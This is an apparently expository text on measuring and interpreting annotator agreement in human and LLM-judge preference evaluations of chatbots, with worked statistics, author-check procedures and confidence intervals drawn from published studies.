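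Independence is a stronger assumption. If both annotators tend to prefer the longer response even when it is worse, they will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will overstate their accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on accuracy that still holds in this case. It assumes only that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For two equally accurate annotators, the chance that both are right is then at least *p*², so *a* is at least *p*² and *p* is at most √*a*. Agreement of 63% means they are right at most 79% of the time. There is no matching lower limit, since annotators who shared every mistake would always agree, however often they were wrong.

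### How mistakes change a win rate

Random mistakes in the labels make the better model's lead look smaller, even in a large sample. They cancel out only when the two models are equally good.

Suppose model X writes the better response on 60% of items, and annotators are right 75.5% of the time. They correctly choose X on 0.6 × 0.755 = 45.3% of items and wrongly choose it on 0.4 × 0.245 = 9.8%. Its measured win rate is 55.1%. In general, if the true win rate is *w*,

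measured win rate = ½ + (2*p* − 1)(*w* − ½)

| Agreement between two annotators | Implied accuracy | Measured win rate when the true rate is 60% | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 58.9% | about 1.3 times |
| 82% | 90% | 58.0% | about 1.6 times |
| 70% | 82% | 56.3% | about 2.5 times |
| 63% | 75.5% | 55.1% | about 4 times |
| 55% | 66% | 53.2% | about 10 times |

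The numbers in the last column grow quickly because halving a lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A researcher who trusts the model can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured lead by 2*p* − 1. Here, dividing 5.1 points by 0.51 gives the original 10. The division also magnifies the sampling error, so it does not make a small study more conclusive.

Collecting more votes on each item also helps. If three annotators are each right 75.5% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time, which raises the measured win rate to 57%. But if the only aim is to find out which model is better, one vote on each of three items gives a stronger test than three votes on one item. Some overlap is still necessary to estimate *p*.

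All of this assumes that annotators' mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the response. If annotators favor long answers and model X writes long ones, their mistakes will raise its win rate.

### When people prefer different things

Perhaps neither response to the parent who asked how to help a daughter make friends is better than the other. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects that the usual practice of treating variation between annotators as noise assumes a ground truth exists.

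Without that assumption, the vote share *v* must replace *p*. The vote share is the proportion of annotators who prefer a given response on one item. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on that item with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)². This formula has the same form as before, but *v* describes how opinion is divided and can differ from item to item. Very different sets of items can therefore produce the same agreement rate.

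Two datasets can have the same agreement rate and win rate even when opinion is divided differently in each. In the first dataset, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other on every item, so two people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In the second, everybody agrees on 36% of the items, and opinion is evenly split on the other 64%. Two people always agree on the unanimous items and agree half the time on the split ones, so they also agree 36% + 32% = 68% of the time. If each model wrote the more popular response equally often, the win rate is 50% in both datasets.

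| Outcome on an item | Every item has an 80% vote share | 36% unanimous, 64% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three people all agree | 52% | 52% |
| Four people all agree | 41% | 44% |
| Four people split 3–1 | 44% | 32% |
| Four people split 2–2 | 15% | 24% |

A third vote on each item does not help to tell the datasets apart. With two options, three people either all agree, in which case all three pairs match, or split 2–1, in which case one pair matches. The pairwise agreement rate therefore determines the share of unanimous items, and a rate of 68% means that 52% of items are unanimous. Four people can split either 3–1 or 2–2, and these datasets differ most in the balance between those two splits.

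In the first dataset, a majority vote of three annotators picks the more popular response about 90% of the time, so extra votes make the labels better. In the second, extra votes don't improve the labels on evenly split items, because the majority is still random. Discarding every contested item would therefore remove noise from the second dataset but useful information from the first. A reward model should learn to score a response with an 80% vote share about 1.4 points above its alternative, and to score evenly split responses the same.

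If a response gets 80% of the votes, perhaps four people in five always prefer it, or perhaps everybody chooses it four times in five. Only repeated judgements by the same people can distinguish these two explanations.

### Near ties

When two responses are about equally good, the vote share is near one half, and agreement is low however carefully people read. A vote share of 90% gives 82% agreement, 70% gives 58%, and 60% gives 52%. Agreement exceeds one half by 2(*v* − ½)², where *v* is the vote share, so halving the more popular response's lead cuts this excess to a quarter.

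Comparing two good models tends to produce more pairs of responses that are hard to choose between than comparing a good model with a bad one. The same annotators, working just as carefully, would then agree less often. So agreement rates are a poor way to compare the annotators in two studies, unless the pairs were about equally hard.

*QLORA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern when evaluating Guanaco, a family of chatbots the researchers had built. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared responses from several chatbots to 80 prompts. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, and it was lower when both systems were strong. The researchers then compared responses from ChatGPT and their largest Guanaco model themselves, and disagreed with each other about many of them. They knew what the comparison was for and weren't rushing through it for pay, so carelessness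 is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that "subjective preferences start to play an important role".

Agreement depends on how close the two responses are on each item, and a win rate near 50% does not prove that most items are near ties. If one model is clearly better at code and the other is clearly better at poetry, annotators could agree on every item while each model wins about half of them.

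### Ranking models with unreliable labels

Researchers often care less about any single item than about which model is better overall, which is easier to establish by averaging over many items. Suppose again that model X's true win rate is 60% and annotators are right 75.5% of the time. With one vote on each of 80 prompts, X would finish ahead only about four times in five. With 953 prompts, the size of another test set that Dettmers and colleagues used, it would almost always finish ahead, even though about a quarter of the labels would still be wrong.

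Dettmers and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the chatbots. On individual items, GPT-4's choices and the majority vote of the human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.25. The system rankings based on the two sets of judgments had a Spearman correlation of 0.55, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers called GPT-4 a "somewhat reliable" alternative to human evaluation. Kappa and rank correlation are on different scales, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but agreement on the ranking was clearly better than one would expect from the item-level kappa.

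A single system can also change a correlation across so few systems a lot. People placed the smallest Guanaco model third out of eight, while GPT-4 placed it last. Without that model, the rankings would differ only in the order of two adjacent models, and the correlation would be above 0.9.

Averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias. GPT-4 rated its own responses much higher than people did, at 1,348 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 1,176 from human annotators. Dettmers and colleagues put the difference at an additional 20% probability of winning. Using more prompts would have given a more precise estimate of that bias without reducing it.

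Votes on individual items may also not add up to a preference between models. Suppose one model gives slightly better parenting advice nine times out of ten, and dangerous advice the tenth time. It wins 90% of comparisons, but many parents would choose the other model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that there is no standard way to combine judgements of single outputs, because one person may count wins while another looks at each system's worst output. They propose a method called system-level probabilistic assessment, in which annotators combine the judgements themselves.

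Each annotator reads outputs from both systems for the same small set of prompts, then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that system X is the better writer. Researchers can also ask for the chance that the other system is better and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. They average the remaining estimates and test whether the average differs from 50%.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this with stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts. The researchers expected the workers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and human stories to the smallest model's. They expected no clear preference between human stories and the largest model's, because earlier work had found that people could not tell the two apart.

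| Comparison | Average estimate that the first is better | Difference in average rating, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest model against smallest | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Second-largest against second-smallest | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest against second-largest | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human against smallest model | 58.0% | 0.82 |
| Human against largest model | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

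The new method recovered all five expected results. Ordinary ratings of individual stories recovered two, and implied that the largest model wrote better than people did. This is decent evidence against averaging five-point ratings, but the study did not include pairwise choices between stories, so we don't know whether the new method would beat them. The results counted as correct were also just the ones the researchers expected, and one of the five was a failure to find a difference.

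The method also has drawbacks. It produces no label for any single item, so it cannot supply training data for a reward model, and it measures how likely a preference is but not how strong. In a second experiment, with generated images, annotators who saw one image from each system were surprisingly confident, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky attribute to a failure to imagine how much each system's output could vary. They recommend showing at least four examples from each system.

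### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers who test a model judge often compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and treat the second figure as the best possible score. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in research papers, university lectures and online discussions. They also describe a team that paid for a new word similarity dataset partly because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on the old ones.

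A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not a ceiling on the judge's score. In the first of the two invented datasets, the more popular response to every item has an 80% vote share, and two people agree 68% of the time. A judge that always predicts the more popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. That is 12 points higher than the agreement between two people, because people are sometimes in the minority.

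In the second dataset, the same strategy gains nothing. The judge matches everyone on the unanimous items and half of the people on the rest, for a score of 68%. These two cases are the extremes. When there are two options and two people agree at rate *a*, the best possible score against one person is between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. The upper bound is the formula for *p* in the noisy-annotator model. For 63% agreement, the range is 63% to 75.5%. Where the best score falls in that range depends on how the vote shares are distributed, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate.

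The range helps check published figures. *ReFigBench* reports 59.1% agreement between people, which puts the upper end at about 71%. If human and automated agreement were measured the same way, even a judge that always predicted the majority preference should not reach the automated judge's 72.4%. This is consistent with the suspicion that the human and automated figures treat ties differently, although the human sample was small enough that chance could also explain the gap.

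Richie and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators chose between two labels, with probabilities that depended on a single variable. A simple program learned from 1,000 of their labels, then labelled 100 new items. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the program's kappa with them was about 0.35. The program's kappa was higher because it always chose the more probable label, which the annotators sometimes did not.

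The program could fall short of human agreement when the annotators relied on a second variable that it had no access to. Something similar may happen when a model judge ignores a quality that people care about, such as whether a reply to a worried parent sounds kind. A judge's agreement with people can therefore be higher or lower than people's agreement with each other.

### The alternative annotator test

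A fairer comparison measures the model and a person against the same annotators. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one annotator at a time and test whether the model represents the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted annotator did. They recommend at least three annotators and say 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose Priya and Tom prefer response A on some item, a third annotator called Ana prefers B, and the model chooses A. The test works as follows:

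1. Leave out Ana. The model matches both remaining annotators and Ana matches neither, so the model does better on this item.
2. Leave out Priya instead. The model and Priya each match Tom but not Ana. This is a draw, and both get credit for it. The same happens when Tom is left out.
3. Repeat this for every item. For each annotator, calculate how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
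4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because model labels are cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's figure is higher than the reduced human one, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. Count the annotators for whom the model succeeds. If it succeeds against at least half of them, it passes.

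Because of the allowance, a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. If Ana did at least as well as the model on 80% of items and the model did at least as well as Ana on 75%, an allowance of 0.1 would lower Ana's rate to 70% and put the model ahead. To pass, the model would also need enough items to show that this lead was not due to chance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With simple instructions, almost every model passed on four datasets, including two about restaurant reviews. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to ordinary preference labelling, in which experts compared a user's conversations with two different language models.

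The MT-Bench result also shows how the ceiling can mislead. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority vote 68% of the time. People would usually conclude from this that GPT-4o had matched human performance, even though a majority vote is easier to match than one person's answer. In the test, GPT-4o did not succeed against any of the three experts. This doesn't prove that it was a worse judge than they were, because the dataset had only 120 items and about two experts on each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to match.

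Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between fixed options, a judge gets the highest possible score on the test by always predicting the majority label. This is appropriate when researchers want one label per item, but it is a poor standard when the minority view matters. Calderon and colleagues therefore propose a modified version for tasks such as detecting offensive language, where a single annotator from an affected group may notice what the others miss.

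Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that the original test needs the same annotators throughout. This is a practical obstacle in crowdwork, where hundreds of people may each judge a handful of items, and it ruled out 11 of the 20 datasets they wanted to use. Their version ignores who gave each label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. A model passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, has grown by less than 10%.

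The researchers tested 18 models, including some from 2026. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used the style of instructions that suited it best. One dataset, of images, had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

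Preference data is harder to interpret. On most of Omar and colleagues' datasets of preferences between generated outputs, alpha among human annotators was below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, because adding noise to labels that are already mostly noise changes little. They therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

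Above that level, alpha among human annotators still does not predict whether a model can replace one of them. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model responses, human alpha was 0.28, and replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33. On a dataset about persuasiveness, human alpha was slightly higher, at 0.31, but the same replacement lowered it to 0.06.

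## How authors check a sample of the annotations

Researchers can judge a sample of the items themselves to find out, in a few hours, whether annotators understood the question as intended. This author check reveals more when they set it up carefully.

### The procedure

Suppose two researchers, Mei and Jonas, have built a chatbot and paid crowdworkers to compare it with a rival on 1,000 prompts. Two workers judged each comparison. Mei and Jonas now want to check 100 of the comparisons.

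They should draw the 100 at random. The first 100 might come from the few workers who started earliest, and items that caught Mei's eye would probably be harder than average. Choosing items by their labels is a subtler mistake. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoided it in a test of AI agents that book rides. A panel of three language models decided whether each agent had completed its task, and a human annotator checked 75 of the verdicts, which the researchers drew at random from passes and failures alike. The annotator disagreed with the panel on seven, and in five of these the panel had failed an agent that the annotator thought had succeeded. If the researchers had sampled only conversations that the panel passed, they would have missed all five.

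Before Mei and Jonas start, someone else should remove the models' names and the workers' labels and shuffle the order of the responses. Mei may favour her own chatbot without noticing if she can see the names, and seeing the labels will make the agreement score too high. Suppose she would match a worker on 65% of items working blind. If she sees the worker's answer and adopts it on a third of the items where she would have disagreed, the score rises to about 77%, although the workers' labels are no better.

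Mei and Jonas should then judge every item separately. If they discuss an item first, one may persuade the other, and the score will no longer measure independent agreement. Researchers in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) otherwise agreed with each other 73% of the time, but *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cites a 95% agreement rate from that study after discussion.

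Authors checking a sample should also use the same instructions, answer options and information as the workers. When Han and colleagues checked the model panel, they gave the annotator the same grading rules, user request and final booking record that the panel had used. Suppose Mei believes a good reply to a worried parent always asks a follow-up question, but this rule wasn't in the instructions. If she applies it, she will count workers as wrong for breaking a rule they never saw.

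The next step is to calculate agreement between crowd workers, between authors, and between workers and authors. With two workers and two authors, each item has one worker–worker pair, one author–author pair and four worker–author pairs. If only one worker had judged each item, Mei and Jonas would need to pay for a second worker's label on the 100 sampled items to tell whether workers agree with each other.

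All three figures should compare one individual with another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single workers matched the researchers 72% of the time on one part of the data, while the most common answer among three workers matched them 77% of the time. Comparing a crowd majority with a single author would therefore overstate how often individual workers agree with the author.

Mei and Jonas should look at all the labels together only after recording the scores, and then read the items on which people disagreed. Without this step, they would know how often people disagreed but not why. They can also test particular suspicions. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* suggests checking whether annotators' ratings of summaries rise with word count, since annotators may have rewarded completeness and ignored how well a summary compressed the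 text. If Mei and Jonas then change any of their own answers, they should still report the original scores.

### The LIMA check

Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts, for a total of 1,500 comparisons. To check the annotations, they chose 50 items at random, about 3% of the total, and collected labels for each from crowdworkers, authors and GPT-4. They scored agreement with tie-discounted accuracy, which gives half a point when exactly one of two annotators calls a tie.

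| Pairing | Tie-discounted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd–crowd | 82% |
| Crowd–author | 81% |
| Author–author | 78% |
| Crowd–GPT-4 | 78% |
| Author–GPT-4 | 79% |

Crowdworkers agreed with the authors about as often as they agreed with each other. If the workers had consistently misread the task, they should have agreed with the authors noticeably less often. The authors agreed with each other least, even though they knew best what they had meant to measure. But the gap between 78% and 82% is only two points out of 50, which is too small to show that the authors were less consistent.

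Zhou and colleagues described the human agreement as decent, given "some degree of subjectivity" in the task. They also concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The scores don't show how often workers picked opposite winners. With one pair of labels per item, 82% is 41 points out of 50. Two workers could reach that by giving the same answer on 41 items and picking opposite winners on the other nine. They could also reach it by giving the same answer on 32 items and earning half a point on each of the other 18, where one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The first pattern would be more worrying for a study meant to find out which model is better.

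The check also combines model comparisons of very different difficulty. If the 50 items were split evenly among the five rival models, each would get ten, which is too few to tell whether people agreed as well on a close comparison, such as LIMA against Bard, as on a lopsided one.

### Why the authors must also check each other

Suppose two authors, Mei and Jonas, find that workers match them on only 65% of items. If Mei and Jonas also match each other on only 65%, the low agreement is no reason to blame the workers, who are doing as well as the authors are. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* recommends collecting labels from more than one researcher for a related reason. A lone researcher who disagrees with the annotators may be the one whose labels are unusual.

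The simple model, in which every item has a better response and mistakes are independent, makes this more precise. Let workers find the better response with probability *p* and authors with probability *q*. If *c* is the crowd–author agreement and *b* is the author–author agreement, then

2*c* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

2*b* − 1 = (2*q* − 1)²

The author–author agreement figure gives *q*, and the crowd–author figure then gives *p*. Without *b*, it would be impossible to tell whether low crowd–author agreement came from careless crowd workers or careless authors.

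Crowd–crowd agreement can then test the model itself. In each row below, crowd–author agreement is 65%.

| Author–author | Crowd–crowd | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | Authors are right about 95% of the time, workers about 67% |
| 65% | 65% | Both groups are right about 77% of the time, or opinion is divided in both |
| 90% | 90% | Each group is consistent, but they judge by different standards |

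The model cannot produce the numbers in the last row, because two groups that make only random mistakes and each agree internally 90% of the time should also agree with each other 90% of the time. A result of 65% suggests that the authors and the workers interpret the instructions differently, and that paying for more careful workers would not help. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case, an earlier study of summaries in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

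The model predicts crowd–author agreement of about 80% from LIMA's figures of 82% between crowd workers and 78% between authors. Zhou and colleagues found 81%. The prediction is rough because the model doesn't account for ties, but the close match gives no reason to think that workers and authors had different standards.

### Checks in other studies

OpenAI's researchers ran a similar comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where annotators chose the better of two summaries. The researchers ignored how strongly each person preferred a summary and dropped every pair that either person had marked as a tie. For their main figure, they used summaries from a single model because they had labelled more of those themselves. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% (± 2 points) of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% (± 4 points) of the time.

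Under the simple model, this would make the annotators right about 90% of the time and the researchers about 84%. The margins of error are too wide to show that the annotators were more accurate, but the researchers had no grounds for treating every disagreement as an annotator's mistake. On the comparisons behind one of the paper's main results, annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. The researchers found that leaving out annotators with poorer agreement did not help.

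In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor compared with the summarization study and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

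They ran the check after collecting the labels. To choose workers, they had identified the roughly 20 who supplied about 80% of the data and assessed the quality of their conversations rather than their agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. The 63% figure is weak support for that theory, but it has other possible explanations, since an open conversation often has nothing to check against, unlike a summary, which can be compared with its source text.

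The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers would have agreed with each other. Under the simple model, if they would have agreed 90% of the time, the workers were right on about 65% of items. If they would have agreed only 63% of the time, the workers were right on about 75%, the same as the researchers.

Some studies have experts repeat annotations, rather than authors or crowdworkers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tested the Tülu family of models with 18 expert annotators, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. The annotators did not see the models' names, and the responses appeared in random order. Two annotators judged each item in a subset. The paper gives the subset's size as 119 items, but the two parts it lists, 63 and 59, add up to 122. Agreement, measured by tie-discounted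 accuracy, was 0.72 with "clearly better" and "slightly better" merged into one rating.

The same annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a single response was acceptable. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because this question had two answers and no option for a tie, but it is plausible that people find it easier to spot an unacceptable response than to choose between two acceptable ones. The sample covered two of the study's three model comparisons, so it gives no direct evidence about agreement on the third. Wang and colleagues took the amount of disagreement as a warning that human evaluations with few examples might be unreliable.

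More recent checks often test labels that models produced. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset with labels from GPT-4. They drew 300 items at random and recruited three PhD students to choose A, B or a tie for each. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of items. Their agreement with six language models ranged from 74% to 90%.

Jin and colleagues published the agreement rate for every pair of annotators, so readers can see differences that an average would hide. One student agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of items, another on 84%, and the third on 79%. The third student also agreed least with the other two. That student might have been less careful or might have wanted something different from a response, and readers could tell which only by examining the individual items.

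Jin and colleagues note that their human agreement is above the 60% to 75% common in earlier work, but their items may have been easier. They collected responses from 65 models of widely varying size and selected ones that differed from each other, which may have left fewer near ties.

| Study | Items checked | Who judged | Kind of check | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 50, random | Authors and crowdworkers | Author check | Tie-discounted accuracy | Crowd–crowd 82%, crowd–author 81%, author–author 78% |
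| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries from one model | Researchers and paid annotators | Author check | Raw agreement, ties removed | Annotator–researcher 77%, researcher–researcher 73% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Labels already collected | Researchers and crowdworkers | Author check | Average agreement | About 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, on Tülu | 119 or 122, random | Two of 18 researchers and students | Repeat annotation by others | Tie-discounted accuracy | 72% |
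| Jin and colleagues | 300, random | Three PhD students | Repeat annotation by others, and a check of model labels | Raw agreement | Between people 77–80%, people with models 74–90% |
| Han and colleagues, on efficiency | 23, chosen for difficulty | Two staff annotators or interns | Repeat annotation by others | Raw agreement | 78.3% (kappa 0.658) |
| Han and colleagues, on task success | 75, random | One staff annotator or intern | Check of model labels by others | Raw agreement | 90.7% (kappa 0.813) |

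The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the annotators, because the studies treated ties differently and asked about different things, from summaries to ride bookings. Only the author checks compare the crowd with the people who wrote the question.

### Random samples and samples of disagreements

Researchers can use a random sample to estimate how often people agree, but it may contain few disagreements. If two researchers check 100 items and agree on 80, they have only 20 disagreements to learn from. Checking items whose existing labels conflict is a more efficient way to find out why people disagree. Researchers can't also use these items to estimate overall agreement, because they chose them for their conflicting labels.

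In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) studied programs that answer questions about pictures. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, which the researchers considered relatively low. To find out why agreement was low, they randomly selected ten cases of maximal disagreement, in which two or three of the five workers had marked the answer as correct.

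In one case, a program said that there were two ceiling lights, and three workers accepted the answer. Two lights were directly visible, but a third appeared as a reflection. The researchers found another question, "What do cats do this so much?", confusing. Two workers accepted a program's answer that a clock was white, although the researchers thought only small parts of it were. Mañas and colleagues concluded that workers were sometimes too lenient, but that in other cases it was hard to decide whether an answer deserved credit.

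Ten cases are enough to show that both causes exist, but too few to estimate how much each contributed to the alpha of 0.62. The researchers also knew how the workers had voted when they examined the cases. The evidence would be stronger if someone who did not know the votes had sorted more cases by cause.

Mañas and colleagues also examined 400 answers that at least four of the five workers had accepted but that matched at most one of ten reference answers. They judged the workers wrong in about 8% of these. This is not the workers' overall error rate, because the researchers had selected only cases where the reference answers gave reason to doubt the workers' judgement.

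Han and colleagues measured how much agreement can depend on which items are checked. Their annotators read two conversations in which an AI agent had successfully booked a ride, then chose the more efficient one or called a tie. The researchers suspected that choosing would be hard when the agents had sent the same number of messages and differed only in how often they had looked things up in the background. A second annotator agreed with the original label on 78.3% of the 23 pairs of this kind and on 100% of 17 other pairs.

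If the 17 were typical of all the pairs outside the difficult group, agreement across all 80 pairs in the set would be about 94%. Quoting 78.3% as the agreement rate for the dataset would therefore be misleading, but if only 94% were quoted, readers would not see that nearly all of the disagreement concerned background lookups. Han and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from a count of lookups whether a lookup had been wasteful or had protected the user's wishes.

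Reading conflicting labels may also show that the question needs changing. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A worker who combines the two must decide how much risk to accept for a more useful answer, and the instructions may not cover this. Mei and Jonas could find such a problem by reading 20 conflicting items, then collect new labels with separate questions and run the check again.

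### Authors as a reference

An author check assumes that the authors' answers are a sound standard for comparison, which they may not be. Zhou and colleagues, for example, stood to benefit from every vote for LIMA, since each one supported their case for training on a small set of examples.

Authors may recognise their own model's answers even when the model names are hidden. LIMA's authors wrote 200 of its training answers themselves and aimed for a uniform tone, in which many answers first acknowledge the question and then respond to it. LIMA's reply to a parent begins, "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" An outside annotator might see ordinary politeness, but an author would probably recognise the style. The authors also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, so some of them may have had firm ideas about what a good answer should contain.

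The direction of the disagreements can show whether this happened, but an agreement score cannot. Suppose Mei disagrees with a worker on 20 of 100 items, and neither of them chooses a tie. If she prefers her own chatbot on ten of the 20, there is no sign of favouritism. If she prefers it on 17, its win rate is 14 points higher under her labels than under the worker's. Agreement is 80% in both cases. The worker could be the biased one, for example because of a dislike of long answers, but Mei now knows which items to reread. Researchers who run an author check should report each group's win rate on the shared items as well as the agreement between them.

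Unwritten conventions are harder to detect because they can raise agreement among authors. Lee and colleagues studied this by having six pairs of researchers act as separate research groups. Everyone rated chatbot responses on a five-point scale for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-sentence definitions. The two members of each pair rated 50 responses separately, discussed their differences for up to half an hour, and then rated again. The goal was an average kappa of 0.7.

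Two pairs had to keep rerating the same 50 responses until their agreement reached 0.7, and both succeeded. The other four pairs received new responses after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. The successful pairs' agreement fell when they first moved to new responses, apparently because some of what they had settled in discussion applied only to the responses they had discussed.

Among the pairs that reached 0.7, annotators agreed more with their partners than with annotators from other pairs, because each pair's written guidelines were different. One pair judged information content by how specific a response was, while another counted sentences and considered whether the information was correct. Two other pairs judged humanlikeness from the response alone, so a response that copied an earlier line of the conversation could score highly. Another two considered the conversation and gave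 such a response a low score. Lee and colleagues compare these rules to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents.

They then gave the guidelines to Mechanical Turk workers who had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a pilot task. The table shows agreement among workers who used the guidelines of the two successful pairs.

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
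|---|---|---|---|
| Both used the first pair's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used the second pair's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Different guidelines clearly reduced agreement on humanlikeness. On information content, workers barely agreed even with the same guidelines, so different guidelines could not reduce agreement much further. The low figures also show that a worker who agrees with the authors on a short pilot may not keep agreeing with them afterward.

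The study used ratings of single responses, and all the participating researchers were co-authors of the paper, so they were not neutral subjects. But the same thing could happen in pairwise comparisons. If Mei and Jonas had privately settled on length as a sign of informativeness, both would choose the long list of ideas for the worried parent. Their author–author score would be high, and a worker who preferred the short reply for its specific suggestion would look careless. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to record or carefully document the discussions where they settle such rules, so that others can judge whether the rules are reasonable.

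The reason to use authors anyway is that they know the intended criterion best. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. Suppose most workers missed a confident falsehood and chose the response containing it. Agreement among them would be high, and another worker would probably make the same choice. A researcher who had written the rule would be more likely to look for the falsehood, and agreement between the crowd and the researcher would fall.

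Colleagues from outside the project, like most of those who judged Tülu's responses, have less reason to favour a particular model, but they may misunderstand what the authors meant. Mei and Jonas could ask one such colleague to judge the same 100 items from the written instructions alone. If the colleague agrees with the workers on most items where the authors and workers differ, the authors are probably relying on something they never wrote down.

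## How much a small checked sample can show

If Zhou and colleagues had drawn a different 50 items for the LIMA check, their crowdworkers would probably have agreed slightly more or less than 82% of the time. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the rate they would have found by checking every item. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each sample, about 95% of the intervals would contain that rate.

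### The interval around 41 out of 50

Suppose the 82% came from 41 matches in 50 items, with no half points for ties. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for a percentage, has this centre and margin:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement, *n* is the number of items, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 41 out of 50, the centre is 0.797 and the margin is 0.105, so the interval runs from about 69% to 90%. If one response to each item is better and mistakes are independent, workers could be right from 81% to 95% of the time.

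A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 71% to 93%, but it fails when *p* is near 0% or 100%. For 50 matches out of 50, its margin is zero, as if the researchers had checked every item. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) advise against it for this reason in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* and recommend an exact interval, which is slightly wider than Wilson's and here runs from about 69% to 91%.

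Small checks remain common. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), one author sorted 50 of a model's failures into three types, and 39 of the labels matched a model judge's. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors judged whether generated workflows were valid and agreed on 20 of the 22 that both labelled.

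| Check | Matches | Agreement | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating Workflow DAGs*, between authors | 20 of 22 | 91% | 72% to 97% |
| Han and colleagues, difficult ride bookings | 18 of 23 | 78% | 58% to 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues, between crowdworkers | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads*, author with model judge | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65% to 87% |
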